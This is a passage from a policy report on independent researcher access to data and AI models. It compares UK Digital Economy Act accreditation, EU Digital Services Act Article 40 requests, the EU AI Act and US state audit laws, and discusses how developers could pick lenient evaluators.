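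The standards deal mainly with procedure, and GA4GH's public descriptions of them don't mention conflicts of interest. Committees that write their own rules on conflicts can make them quite lenient. Under the *RDC GPAP DAC terms of reference* of CNAG, a Spanish genomics center, committee members must disclose a potential conflict, such as an existing collaboration with the applicant, but they don't automatically have to withdraw. The member and the committee decide whether the conflict is serious. The center can add or remove committee members.

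Disclosing conflicts of interest has limited value here, for the reasons Moore and colleagues gave about auditors. It works even less well when every committee member comes from the same laboratory, because they all share the conflict. Recusal rules help only if some members are outsiders. EGA warns that no procedural standards apply to all committees, so an applicant can't count on a committee having disclosure or recusal rules.

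### Which parts carry over to AI models

According to GHGA, a German genome archive, a data access committee usually asks whether a proposed use fits the donors' consent, while an ethics committee considers the full range of ethical issues. The consent test has no direct equivalent for an AI model, because the many people whose writing went into its training data didn't sign forms specifying who could later study the weights.

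A developer can't cite donors' consent as a reason to refuse a researcher, but an AI board would also lack the most definite test that genomic committees have, which is whether a project fits the consent form. Because that form is written before anyone applies, it limits the reasons a committee can invent later to keep out a critic. An AI board would need to write a substitute in advance, such as Kembery and Reed's grid of access types and user groups. Otherwise its members would have to judge each project on its merits, which genomic committees often avoid. METADAC, for instance, reviewed scientific quality only when a project would use up a limited supply of blood or other samples. Researchers can query a stored model without using it up, so an AI board could follow the same rule and review scientific quality only when the developer's staff or computing power was scarce.

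The conflict of interest carries over to AI much better. A developer that fears a rival or a critic is in the same position as a laboratory whose published result somebody wants to check, and it usually has more money at stake. Geneticists often use an embargo, which protects a scientist who wants to publish first by stopping other users from publishing for a set period. That wouldn't be enough for an AI developer, because a finding that its model is dangerous would hurt it just as much a year later.

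Developers might be more willing to open retired models to researchers than new ones, because the trade secrets in a model's design should become less valuable to competitors as the technology moves on. But they might still refuse, as the geneticists who withheld data after publication did, even though their competitive reason for doing so had also weakened.

An AI board shouldn't copy every criterion from genomics. METADAC asked whether a project might upset participants or harm the study as a whole, which makes sense for a study that depends on thousands of volunteers continuing to take part. But data holders can also be sensitive about their own reputations. *Balancing the local and the universal in maintaining ethical access*, a paper about Generation Scotland, cites research that listed control over analyses that may damage reputations as one of the difficulties of sharing data. If an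 AI board refused projects that might harm the developer, it would turn away the critics it was created to admit, even if its members were independent.

EGA advises committees to check that applicants have an institutional email address and evidence of qualifications, such as publications, and NIH accepts only senior staff. These rules make sure that an employer shares responsibility if something goes wrong, but they would also exclude some useful people who have no institution. The registration scheme for the technical safe harbor had the same problem.

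NIH's low rate of violations doesn't show that sharing model weights would be safe. When 64 users had the wrong dataset, NIH knew who they were and could tell them to destroy it, but Meta couldn't undo the LLaMA leak. NIH's record is more relevant to research on the developer's own servers, where a violation would more often mean misusing access than losing control of the model.

The pressure that makes producers of genomic data accept an outside committee may be the hardest thing to reproduce for AI. Public bodies and charities fund much of genetics and can attach conditions to their money. Murtagh and colleagues quote the Wellcome Trust's funding strategy, which calls for an independent, accountable body to make decisions when a study can't fully tell participants how researchers will use their data. The largest AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, who have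 less reason to insist on access for critics.

Checking applicants' credentials would need less agreement from developers. In Lawson's survey, 34% of respondents named checking an applicant's identity and credentials as a common cause of delay, and 23% named checking the institution. Each committee repeats these checks for people other committees have already approved. Shabani, Thorogood and Murtagh suggest that a common body could confirm who researchers are and where they work, so that researchers could show the same credentials to every committee. Britain already accredits researchers who want to use government data, and decides separately whether to release the data.

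## Accreditation under the UK Digital Economy Act: separating vetting from ownership

British government departments collect records on people's earnings, benefits and schooling that social scientists want to study. The Digital Economy Act 2017 lets departments give researchers de-identified versions of these records if the UK Statistics Authority has accredited the researcher, the project and the facility that handles the data. The Authority is a public body that answers to the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures, not to ministers. It decides who is fit to use government data, but the department that holds the data still decides whether to release it. A genomic data access committee usually makes both decisions at once.

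### What the Act allows

Section 64 of the Act says that a public authority may disclose information it holds to someone doing research. If the information relates to a particular person or company, the disclosure has to meet six conditions:

1. Somebody first removes names and other identifying details, so that nobody is reasonably likely to work out who the data is about.
2. Everyone who prepares the data takes reasonable steps to prevent leaks.
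3. The data comes from the public authority itself or from someone who prepared it.
4. The Authority has accredited the research.
5. The Authority has accredited everyone who prepares, receives or uses the data.
6. Everyone who prepares or discloses the data takes account of an official code of practice.

The Act excludes data that health and adult social care bodies hold for those services. Public authorities may charge for answering a request, but no more than the work costs them. A department can't use an inflated fee to deter a researcher it dislikes, although the real cost of preparing old or messy records may still deter them.

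Someone who passes on personal information that identifies a person can go to prison for up to two years if they know that the Act forbids it or are reckless about whether it does. The exceptions include whistleblowing, legal proceedings and journalism in the public interest. They don't apply to data from HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, which has separate and stricter rules.

The Act also protects the department. A disclosure that follows the rules doesn't breach any duty of confidence, so a department that promised to keep records secret may still release them for research, though it doesn't have to. A similar law could protect AI developers that admit accredited researchers and punish researchers who leak. Developers might then worry less about liability, although prosecuting a researcher wouldn't recover leaked weights.

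### Accrediting the facility, the researcher and the project

The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Code of Practice and Accreditation Criteria* (2018) sets the conditions now in force. A facility must show the Authority that it is "fit and proper" for the work, based on the facility's skills, experience, equipment and policies. It must also meet government security standards, train its staff, accept audits and appear on a public register. Some facilities link and de-identify records, some give researchers access to the resulting data, and some do both. A department can run its own facility, but that facility must also be accredited.

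A similar rule for AI would require a developer that hosts research on its own servers to prove to an outside body that it can do so properly. The body could check, for instance, that the developer keeps the model unchanged during a study, which nobody could make Meta do with its feed in 2020.

Researchers need either a degree with a significant proportion of mathematics or statistics, or at least three years of quantitative research experience. They also have to take any training the Authority requires, sign a declaration and agree to be on a public register. Accreditation lasts five years and covers any number of projects, though each project must be accredited separately. People who don't yet have the skills can get provisional accreditation if a fully accredited researcher supervises them. None of these conditions requires an employer, so a freelance statistician could qualify, although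 the US National Institutes of Health would turn the same person away.

A project must be lawful, ethical and in the public interest. Applicants must request suitable data and no more than the project needs, name all its researchers, and make its results public. The Authority can accredit a project for up to five years.

Because the Authority doesn't vet people for any one department, other organizations can reuse its work. In March 2025 Research Data Scotland proposed applying the same conditions to projects that go through its own access service. The Authority's Research Accreditation Panel supported this as long as it kept the final decision on accreditation under the Act, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 31 March 2025* (2025). In December 2025 health officials proposed accrediting NHS data facilities in the same way, with the health secretary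 awarding the accreditation and the panel advising. The Authority wanted a single accreditation for both systems, with extra health requirements "bolted on", according to its minutes. Rival AI developers could also accept one check of a researcher's identity and training, and add their own security requirements for especially dangerous models.

### An economist checks an official figure

An economist might suspect that an official employment estimate is wrong and want to link the survey answers behind it, which the Office for National Statistics (ONS) holds, with payroll records from HMRC. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel* (2026) sets out the procedure in terms of reference dated June 2026.

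The economist, already accredited as a researcher, applies through the facility where the work will take place. Both ONS and HMRC should agree to release their data before the panel considers the project. In rare cases where this is difficult, the panel can accredit a project on condition that the data holder agrees later.

Staff at the facility check the application against a standard tool that the panel has approved. If the project complies, the Authority accredits it without waiting for the panel, which later receives a report on projects approved this way. The panel decides only on projects referred to it for independent advice.

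Suppose the facility refers this application to the panel, perhaps because linking the two sets of records might make some people identifiable. Panel members normally consider applications by correspondence and have five working days to respond. At least four must reply, including one independent member, and every member assigned to the application must approve it. Previously, the panel selected three members for each application, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework*. Because approval must be unanimous, a single skeptic can prevent approval by correspondence, though the panel can move the discussion to a meeting.

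If the panel approves, the project goes on a public register. The economist then works inside the facility's secure system, and its staff check any results before releasing them. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Framework Frequently Asked Questions*, the staff look for details that could identify someone. They have no power to remove a finding because it embarrasses ONS.

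If the panel rejects the project, the terms require it to publish summary information and its reasons. The economist has 28 working days to appeal, but only on the ground that the panel departed from its procedures or that there was some other serious irregularity. An applicant can't appeal just because they think the panel misjudged the public interest.

The appeals panel, whose decision is final, consists of the Research Accreditation Panel's chair, one of its independent members and the chair of a separate data ethics committee. The independent member should, where possible, not have taken part in the original decision. The accreditation panel's chair may not have taken part either, because the chair doesn't have to review applications by correspondence. But the chair still has an interest in defending the accreditation panel's procedures. The appeals panel must meet within 15 working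 days of the deadline for appeals, so it might not meet until almost nine weeks after the rejection.

### Challenging official statistics counts as a public benefit

The economist's wish to prove ONS wrong counts in the project's favor. The 2018 criteria list six ways research can serve the public interest. One is to "replicate, validate, challenge or review" existing research, including official statistics, and another is to improve knowledge of social or economic trends or challenge widely accepted analyses. None of the six concerns whether the findings could damage the department that supplied the data. By contrast, METADAC, the British committee for genomic and social data, asked whether a project might harm the study whose data it used.

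The British rule would be easy to copy for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic favor proposals that fit their own priorities. Under a similar rule, checking a developer's published safety claims would count as a good reason for access, whatever the developer's priorities.

The protection isn't complete, however. The panel says it asks whether a project has "demonstrable analytical merit" and is feasible. Neither is a separate condition in the published criteria, although the terms of reference require the panel to judge projects only by those criteria. Both questions are sensible, but they leave room for members who believe the official figure to decide that a project challenging it has little merit. The accompanying code of practice also describes challenges to existing research more narrowly than the criteria do, as ones that lead to improvements in it, and a critic can't know beforehand whether a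 study will do that.

The Authority can also withdraw accreditation from a researcher who has "brought the accreditation scheme into disrepute". The criteria don't define this phrase, and a researcher who publicly accused the Authority of protecting ONS might wonder whether it applied to them. The panel's minutes from December 2024 to December 2025 don't record anyone losing accreditation for this reason. An AI board would still do better to list the specific kinds of misconduct for which a researcher could lose access.

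### A department can still refuse

Accreditation qualifies a researcher to receive data but does not oblige anyone to provide it. The Act says that information "may" be disclosed, and the 2018 code calls it a "permissive gateway". The Authority's answers to common questions say that research use is always at the data owner's discretion. HMRC's staff guidance, *Information disclosure Gateways with other government departments*, likewise says that HMRC considers the cost and its data protection duties even when the Act would allow a disclosure.

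If HMRC turned the economist down, the Authority couldn't overrule it. The part of the Act on research doesn't require a department to give reasons or answer by a deadline, and the appeals process covers only the panel's own conduct. The Act lets HMRC charge researchers for the work, which weakens its concern about cost. But HMRC may not have staff to spare, and an outsider couldn't easily tell whether a claimed shortage was real.

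In May 2025, officials from the Department for Business and Trade and from ONS presented a project called "Analysis to Incentivize Business Growth", which needed data from both ONS and HMRC. HMRC hadn't yet agreed, and some panel members asked whether they should decide before HMRC did. The Authority's head of legal services told them that the accreditation criteria didn't require the data holder's approval first, and that its absence shouldn't block an otherwise suitable project.

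The panel accredited the project as exploratory, using only ONS data until HMRC agreed, and promised another special meeting to consider an updated application after that. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 15 May 2025* (2025) record a worry that applicants might use the panel's approval to press holders to release data. The panel put off the general question, but under the June 2026 terms holders should normally decide first.

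The risk the panel saw could be an advantage for critics of an AI company. If an independent body had already found that a researcher was competent, the project was in the public interest and the facility was secure, the developer would have to explain a refusal on other grounds. It could still refuse, as it could under the Stanford proposal for an advisory review board, but its reasons would be easier to judge. When the holder decides first, it can refuse before any outside body has considered the project, and the public may never learn of the request.

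A facility can also restrict outside access while keeping its accreditation. In September 2025 the panel heard that ONS's Integrated Data Service would concentrate on the office's own core statistics. The service would let existing projects continue but no longer accept unsolicited outside applications for new ones. Panel members asked whether researchers could get the same data through another ONS facility, the Secure Research Service, and requested further updates. At the same meeting they continued the Integrated Data Service's accreditation, partly so that existing outside collaborations could continue, according to the UK Statistics Authority's minutes. Under the 2018 criteria the Authority may withdraw accreditation from a facility that stops providing its service, but withdrawal wouldn't have restored access for outside researchers.

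ONS had good reason to cut back. Its permanent secretary wrote in the UK Statistics Authority's *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026) that it had taken on too much optional work and needed to repair its main economic figures. But outside researchers still lost a way to get data because the holder's priorities had changed, much as newcomers lost the ability to fine-tune OpenAI's models when the company began closing that service.

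### Approvals, rejections and waiting times

The UK Statistics Authority had accredited more than 6,400 researchers, 12 facilities and nearly 1,300 projects by the end of July 2026, according to its consultation page, *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026). That is about 190 projects a year since October 2019, when its list of projects under the Act begins, and more than four times the pace of Yale's clinical trial project. These totals show that a public body can vet researchers in large numbers, but they don't include the researchers it turned away.

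The UK Statistics Authority's *Public Registers* (2026) list each accredited project and its researchers, the data they used, the facility and the date of accreditation, but not failed applications. The panel received performance figures for 2024 and 2025 at its December meetings, but the minutes give no numbers for rejections or waiting times. Without a count of rejections, this report can't compare the scheme's approval rate with those of other schemes.

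Even a complete list of the panel's rejections would leave out many failed attempts to get data. If a department refuses to release its data, the application normally stops before it reaches the panel. Measuring access properly would require counting every request made to a data holder, including those that never became formal applications.

The panel doesn't seem satisfied with what it knows about delays. In December 2024 it asked for figures covering the researcher's whole journey, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 4 December 2024* (2024). Three months later it asked facilities for standardized service times. In December 2025 its chair, Paul Boyle, cited a report by a public research funder, the Economic and Social Research Council, on researchers' concerns with the data pipeline. He noted that reviews of facilities focus on security and capability,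 without regular feedback from users.

The five working days that panel members get to respond are therefore probably a small part of the wait. Researchers also need the data holders' agreement, and the facility has to prepare the data and later check the results. In 2025 the Secure Research Service delayed several projects over the risk that someone could re-identify people in the data. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 23 June 2025* (2025) record that the panel discussed what "reasonably likely" means in the Act's first condition, seven years after the research provisions came into force.

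Duplicate paperwork also causes delay. To reduce it, the Authority and Administrative Data Research UK, a partnership that promotes research on government records, designed one application form for all the facilities and began testing it in late 2025. The panel had also discussed a single approval process that would include the data holders. An AI board could meet its own deadlines and still leave researchers waiting for months if the developer was slow to set up the model, so it would need deadlines for the developer too.

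### How independent is the panel?

The panel's terms require an independent chair and at least six independent members, who should be senior researchers from different fields and sectors. They also require at least three representatives of government data providers and a senior representative of the National Statistician, the country's chief official statistician. The current list has 18 members. Seven, including the chair, are independent, and the other 11 represent government departments, the devolved administrations and related public bodies. HMRC has two members, one of whom runs its data sharing.

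So the holders vote on who may qualify for their data. METADAC didn't allow this, and Johnson & Johnson can't do it at Yale. A meeting needs at least four members present, including the chair or the chair's nominee and at least one independent member, so officials could be in the majority. At the May 2025 meeting, they had seven of the ten places.

Members must tell the secretariat about outside interests relevant to the panel's work. Where appropriate, they should withdraw from decisions that create a conflict of interest or might appear to. The secretariat also considers conflicts when it assigns applications. But the rule doesn't specify whether an official has a conflict whenever a project uses data from their own department. Members from HMRC and ONS attended the May meeting, and the minutes don't record either withdrawing. Their presence was useful because they could explain their departments'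 data to the other members.

The ties to ONS are closer. ONS is the part of the Authority that produces statistics, and the panel's members include an ONS director, who represents the National Statistician. The National Statistician appoints the panel's chair and convenes appeals. Until 2025 the National Statistician was also the Authority's chief executive. The Authority then split the role, and the post of National Statistician was vacant in June 2026, when the current terms of reference appeared. The panel reports to the Authority's board through the chief executive, Darren Tierney, who also runs ONS.

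ONS also runs some of the facilities that the panel accredits. Between December 2024 and December 2025, the panel considered 17 assessments of facilities at its five regular meetings, four of them for ONS services. It approved all 17, one with a condition. In March 2025, one of the two officials who presented the assessment of ONS's Data Access Platform worked for ONS. If a facility appeals against a refusal, ONS's chief security officer joins the appeals panel. The facilities may all have deserved approval, since assessors can get problems fixed before a case reaches the panel. But this record doesn't show whether the panel would refuse an ONS facility that should be refused.

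There is some evidence that the panel will reject proposals from ONS, its parent organization. In December 2024 ONS's Integrated Data Service asked it to consider a broad program of research as a test case, and the panel found the proposal too vague to meet the accreditation criteria. It wanted specific research questions, methods and regular progress reports. The refusal was mild, because the panel also told its secretariat to help the service try again.

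The Authority has also allowed strong public criticism of ONS. The Authority's regulatory arm, the Office for Statistics Regulation, reported widespread concern about the quality of survey data, and an independent review that the Authority helped commission found deep-seated problems at ONS. The law keeps the regulator separate from the people who produce statistics, but the panel doesn't have that separation. Critics of ONS's figures need the panel to be separate even more when the quality of those figures is in doubt.

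The conflict may matter less than it appears on paper, because ONS has little need to influence the panel when it can keep its data from a critic by refusing to share it. If the panel's approval obliged departments to hand over their records, data holders would have a strong reason to want friendly members and favorable rules. An AI board with power over developers would therefore need stricter membership rules than the British panel has, starting with no votes for the companies.

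### The 2026 consultation

On July 31, 2026, the UK Statistics Authority began consulting on new accreditation criteria. It wrote that the 2018 criteria were more than five years old and that research, technology and society had changed. The draft criteria differ from the 2018 ones in several ways.

| | 2018 criteria | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's background | Degree with a significant proportion of mathematics or statistics, or three years of quantitative research | Degree with training in analysis or research methods, or two years of applied research |
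| Location | Facility must answer to UK law | Researchers may use the data only while in the UK, and facilities must block access from abroad |
| Speed | No set service times | Facility must set and monitor times for preparing data, giving access and checking results |
| Publication | All results, when the project ends | Results within a reasonable time, with delays or omissions in exceptional cases |
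| Facility's fees | Cost recovery only | Any fees the facility can lawfully charge |
| Challenging official statistics | Counts as in the public interest | No change |

The new rules on qualifications would admit more kinds of researcher, including people trained in mixed methods, which combine statistics with interviews or other qualitative work. Similar rules would help an AI board, since some useful studies of chatbots come from people who interview users or read conversations closely.

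The restriction on location would exclude anyone working abroad, however well qualified. The panel had already moved toward this in September 2025, when it accredited a facility at the University of Dundee on condition that it monitor users' locations. For data about British residents, such a rule mostly burdens foreign academics. For AI the burden would be much greater, because people all over the world use models built by a few American companies and have their own reasons to examine them.

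The publication rule would allow researchers to leave out details that would "jeopardise the research's contributions to the public interest". The wording is vague enough that a department might argue that a damaging result would undermine trust in a useful program. But the Authority would decide this, not the department, and the reason would go on a public register. By contrast, nobody outside Anthropic can overrule its redactions of METR's reports.

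The draft also describes commercially sensitive and policy-sensitive information as needing stronger security, but it doesn't make sensitivity a reason to reject a project. AI developers could treat their trade secrets the same way and tighten the conditions of access before they consider refusing it.

The consultation's official closing date was October 23, 2026. The Royal Statistical Society's list, *Upcoming policy consultations*, still showed it as open in mid-November, with a closing date of December 31, 2027. The later date may be a mistake or an extension. The Authority doesn't appear to have announced an outcome.

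The Authority's board has the final say on the criteria. The Act requires the Authority to consult ministers, the data protection regulator and others before changing them, but doesn't require a vote in Parliament. A future board could therefore remove the explicit protection for people who challenge official statistics, as long as it kept a general public-interest test. Removing the similar wording in the code of practice would be harder, because either house of Parliament can block changes to the code.

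Revising the criteria could not make a department release its data, because the Act itself gives departments the right to refuse. Parliament would have to amend the Act to require release, much as EU lawmakers have required large online platforms to give vetted researchers certain data.

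## Laws that take part of the choice away from the company

Since October 2025, academics who want internal data from a large social network or search engine have been able to apply to a European regulator, and the company has no veto. This right comes from Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms. A platform that defies a regulator's request risks a fine.

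The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is aimed mainly at online platforms and applies to AI models only in limited cases. But it has a detailed procedure for giving researchers access even when a company objects, which most of the newer AI laws lack.

### A request under Article 40

Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each company deals with the regulator of the EU country where it is established, which for most of them is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure.

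Suppose a sociologist in Madrid wants to know whether a video platform steers teenagers toward material about self-harm.

1. **Application.** The sociologist applies through an EU portal, either to the Irish regulator or to the Spanish one, which makes a preliminary assessment and passes the file on. The sociologist has to belong to a research organization, be free of commercial interests and disclose who is funding the work. They must also show that they can keep the data secure, that they need it, and that they are studying a "systemic risk" in the EU (a broad harm, such as illegal content or damage to elections or children). Finally, they must promise to publish the results free of charge.
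2. **Decision.** The Irish regulator has 80 working days either to send the platform a formal "reasoned request" or to tell the sociologist why it won't. It can take longer if it explains the delay.
3. **Terms.** The regulator decides how the sociologist will get the data and for how long. It has to consider the platform's trade secrets and suggested terms, but those suggestions don't bind it. If it requires a secure computing environment, the operator has to provide enough computing power for the project.
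4. **Objections.** The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on only two grounds. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that providing it would create a serious vulnerability in its security or in the protection of confidential information. It also has to propose an alternative. The regulator decides within another 15 days.
5. **Mediation.** If the platform still disagrees, it can ask for mediation, at its own expense. The regulator doesn't have to take part, and if the talks fail, its decision stands. The platform can also go to court.
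6. **Access.** The platform provides the data, along with whatever the sociologist needs to understand it, such as codebooks and changelogs (records of changes to a system). It can't add its own storage rules or ban standard analytical tools unless the regulator's request allows that.

The regulator can later end the sociologist's access if they no longer meet the conditions, according to *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a guide to the Irish process by the law firm Matheson.

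Some of these rules would have helped the academics who studied Facebook during the 2020 election. They might have learned about Meta's emergency changes to the feed from a changelog. The regulation also limits refusals for business reasons. The Commission explains that commercial considerations shouldn't automatically justify keeping researchers out, but may justify stricter security or confidentiality.

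The regulator has limited discretion too. Under the wording reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, it "shall" grant vetted status to researchers who show that they meet all the conditions. But it still has to judge whether a request is proportionate, and a cautious regulator could use that condition to reject a project it found troublesome. The regulation requires it to publish an overview of every request it sends to a platform, but not of the applications it rejects, so the EU portal, like Britain's public registers, will show only the successful applications.

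### The first applications

Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media companies. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that no researcher had yet obtained access.

That was still true in September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search* (Bruns, 2026), which summarizes a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Platforms therefore had no approved requests to dispute, and nobody knows how well the limits on their objections will work.

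Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their own rejection in *If at first you don't succeed*. They applied in October 2025, and the regulator turned them down in February 2026 because their application fell short on five of seven points. They did get reasons, which AI developers' own programs don't promise. But the answer took about four months, and a successful applicant could wait much longer. If a platform used every stage of objection and mediation and withheld the data throughout, the deadlines would add up to nearly eight months.

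The DSA has a separate procedure for data that is already public, such as posts and likes, in which the platform itself vets the researchers. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that the European Commission found X, formerly Twitter, accepted only 4.7% of requests. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Those X did accept got access equivalent to a service that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month, as Marsh and Seiling (2026) point out in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*.

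Researchers can also sue over public data. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International access for research on Hungary's upcoming elections. The group had lost an earlier case about German elections because the court thought it had waited too long to sue. In July the Commission accepted X's promises of faster vetting and free access. In *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, Samuel (2026) doubted that the promises would last and noted that none of the X applicants in a public tracker had received direct access.

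So far X has approved 4.7% of requests, and the regulators have approved none. Comparing these rates is unfair to the regulators, who were handling far more sensitive data under a procedure less than a year old and had yet to answer many of their applicants. But the figures do show that taking the decision away from the company doesn't by itself give researchers access.

Central review can handle more requests than this. A French committee that oversees confidential government statistics reviews nearly 750 requests a year and covers 579 sources, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*. Its applicants can find out which records exist, while researchers who want a platform's internal data often have to guess what it holds. The DSA requires platforms to publish catalogs of their data, but Weller described the catalogs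 as superficial.

### ChatGPT and Article 40

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and Article 40 will apply to OpenAI from January 2027. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* calls ChatGPT the first generative AI service to come under the DSA's strictest rules.

A researcher could then request records of how ChatGPT chooses the news sites it cites. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, has already applied for data on a similar question about Google's AI-written search summaries. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in September that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access, but AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes only a request.

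It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the law covers. The Commission counted the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, but many conversations don't involve search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a related system whose risks OpenAI has to assess.

Even on that reading, Article 40 gives access to data. The Commission's examples include user profiles, records of what people saw, and results of tests of new features, but not a model's weights or a chance to fine-tune it. If a researcher asked for weights, OpenAI could object that they were trade secrets. A regulator might let a researcher study stored conversations but not run the model that produced them, though the conversations alone could be valuable.

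### The EU's AI law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. It doesn't require developers to hire an outsider for this.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself when the developer's documents aren't enough to judge whether the company is following the law, or when the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk. It may appoint independent experts to do the work, and they must have no ties to any AI provider. The Commission can request source code and access to the model through an API or other technical means. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2, 2026, according to The Next Web.

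Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission chooses who examines a model and the developer must cooperate, so the company has no say in the choice. But the Commission also decides whether to evaluate a model at all. The experts work on the Commission's behalf, and academics can't apply for an evaluation, even if they have a good research question.

The code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on outside evaluation, but signing it is voluntary. Companies that sign agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and couldn't find a suitable evaluator.

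After release, signatories promise free access for an adequate number of outside evaluators. This includes access to the version with the fewest safeguards, with an exception for models similar to safe ones. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They agree not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally not to delay publication by more than 30 business days.

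This combines deep access with much of the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues wanted in 2024. But the developer still writes the criteria and picks the evaluators. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it meets the Act's binding duties, which other companies have to show some other way. Meta declined to sign when the code appeared in 2025.

### American laws on qualified evaluators

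American states have focused on who may call themselves an independent evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues compared the laws enacted or proposed as of October 2026.

California passed SB 813 in September. Under the law, organizations can apply to a state agency to become independent verification organizations (IVOs), and they must show expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers don't have to use an IVO. Another California law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

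Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May, sets up a pilot in which the state can approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Companies may volunteer for an assessment, and those that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. This gives companies a reason to seek an assessment, but also to look for the most lenient IVO.

Illinois went further with SB 315, enacted in July. From 2028, large developers of the most advanced models will need an annual independent audit focused on catastrophic risks. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers, but the law doesn't specify who will designate them.

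Who pays for the audits depends on how "financially independent" is interpreted. If it only bars an auditor from owning the developer's shares or doing other business with it, the developer could still pay the audit fee, as factories did in Gujarat. If it also rules out the fee, someone else will have to fund the audits. Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic, would be a good test of the phrase.

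Congress has considered stricter rules. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. An earlier discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also called for audits twice a year, by IVOs licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that already tests models. Nobody could sue these IVOs for carelessly missing a serious flaw, only for willful misconduct. That might attract more evaluators, but it would also remove one of the few penalties for careless work.

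Anthropic circulated its own draft bill. It would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a license and that the government would have to prove its case in court. The draft would override some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

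Dario Amodei's November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed stronger legislation that would make risk assessments mandatory, require outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. Anthropic's voluntary arrangements would become legal duties for both it and its competitors. The legislation would end developers' power to pick their evaluators only if someone else assigned them.

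### Who is qualified, and who gets the job

A law can decide which evaluators are qualified and still let the developer pick one of them. Suppose a regulator approves five evaluators, whose chances of finding a serious flaw are 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. If the regulator assigns one at random, the chance of finding the flaw is 40%. A developer that knows how the evaluators differ and wants the audit to find nothing can pick the weakest, which reduces the chance to 20%.

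The regulator could respond by raising its standards enough to remove the two weakest evaluators from the approved list. A randomly assigned evaluator would then find the flaw 50% of the time, and the developer's favorite 40%. Better licensing helps a lot, but the developer's choice still matters as long as some approved evaluators are more likely to find the flaw than others.

Gujarat's old audit system came close to licensing without assignment, because factories picked among certified firms, and false reports were common there.

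In their comparison, Kalkar and colleagues identify who would designate evaluators under each American law or bill, but they don't identify any body that would assign those evaluators to companies. The table therefore treats the developer as choosing the auditor wherever a law or bill requires an audit without naming anyone else to do so.

| Law or proposal | Must the company cooperate? | Who decides who is qualified? | Who picks the examiner for a particular job? |
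|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, internal data | Yes | National regulator | Researchers put themselves forward; the regulator approves them |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Yes | The Commission, under criteria in the Act | The Commission |
| EU code of practice | Only if it signs | The developer, under the code's criteria | The developer |
| California SB 813 | No | Government Operations Agency | The developer, if it wants an evaluation |
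| Connecticut HB 5222 | No | The state, which may approve up to five | The company, if it wants an evaluation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | Not specified | The developer |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Yes | Commerce Department | The developer |

Licensing may also make a weak audit look better than it is. A reader who learns that a developer picked its own evaluator now has an obvious reason to be cautious. If the evaluator has a state designation, the reader might assume that the state also chose it for the job.

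A law that requires an audit doesn't guarantee a thorough one. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which the paper considers the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the paper says the top two levels aren't yet feasible. A law that required a yearly audit without specifying the level could let developers decide how much their auditors see.

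### Cost, secrecy and capture

The Illinois law and the federal bills cover large developers, for whom the labor of a compulsory audit need not be expensive, though opponents can object to the cost. METR needed only a few people to study how fast Anthropic was improving its models. A full audit would cover many more subjects, but Anthropic and Accenture already plan to spend heavily on evaluation.

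A shortage of good evaluators may be a bigger problem than a shortage of money. If several developers need audits twice a year and only a few evaluators can do them well, the law could produce many hurried reports. Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring independent evaluation only where the possible harm justifies it, and spending public money on training evaluators. Two of the four authors work for Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company, so they have a business interest in a larger market.

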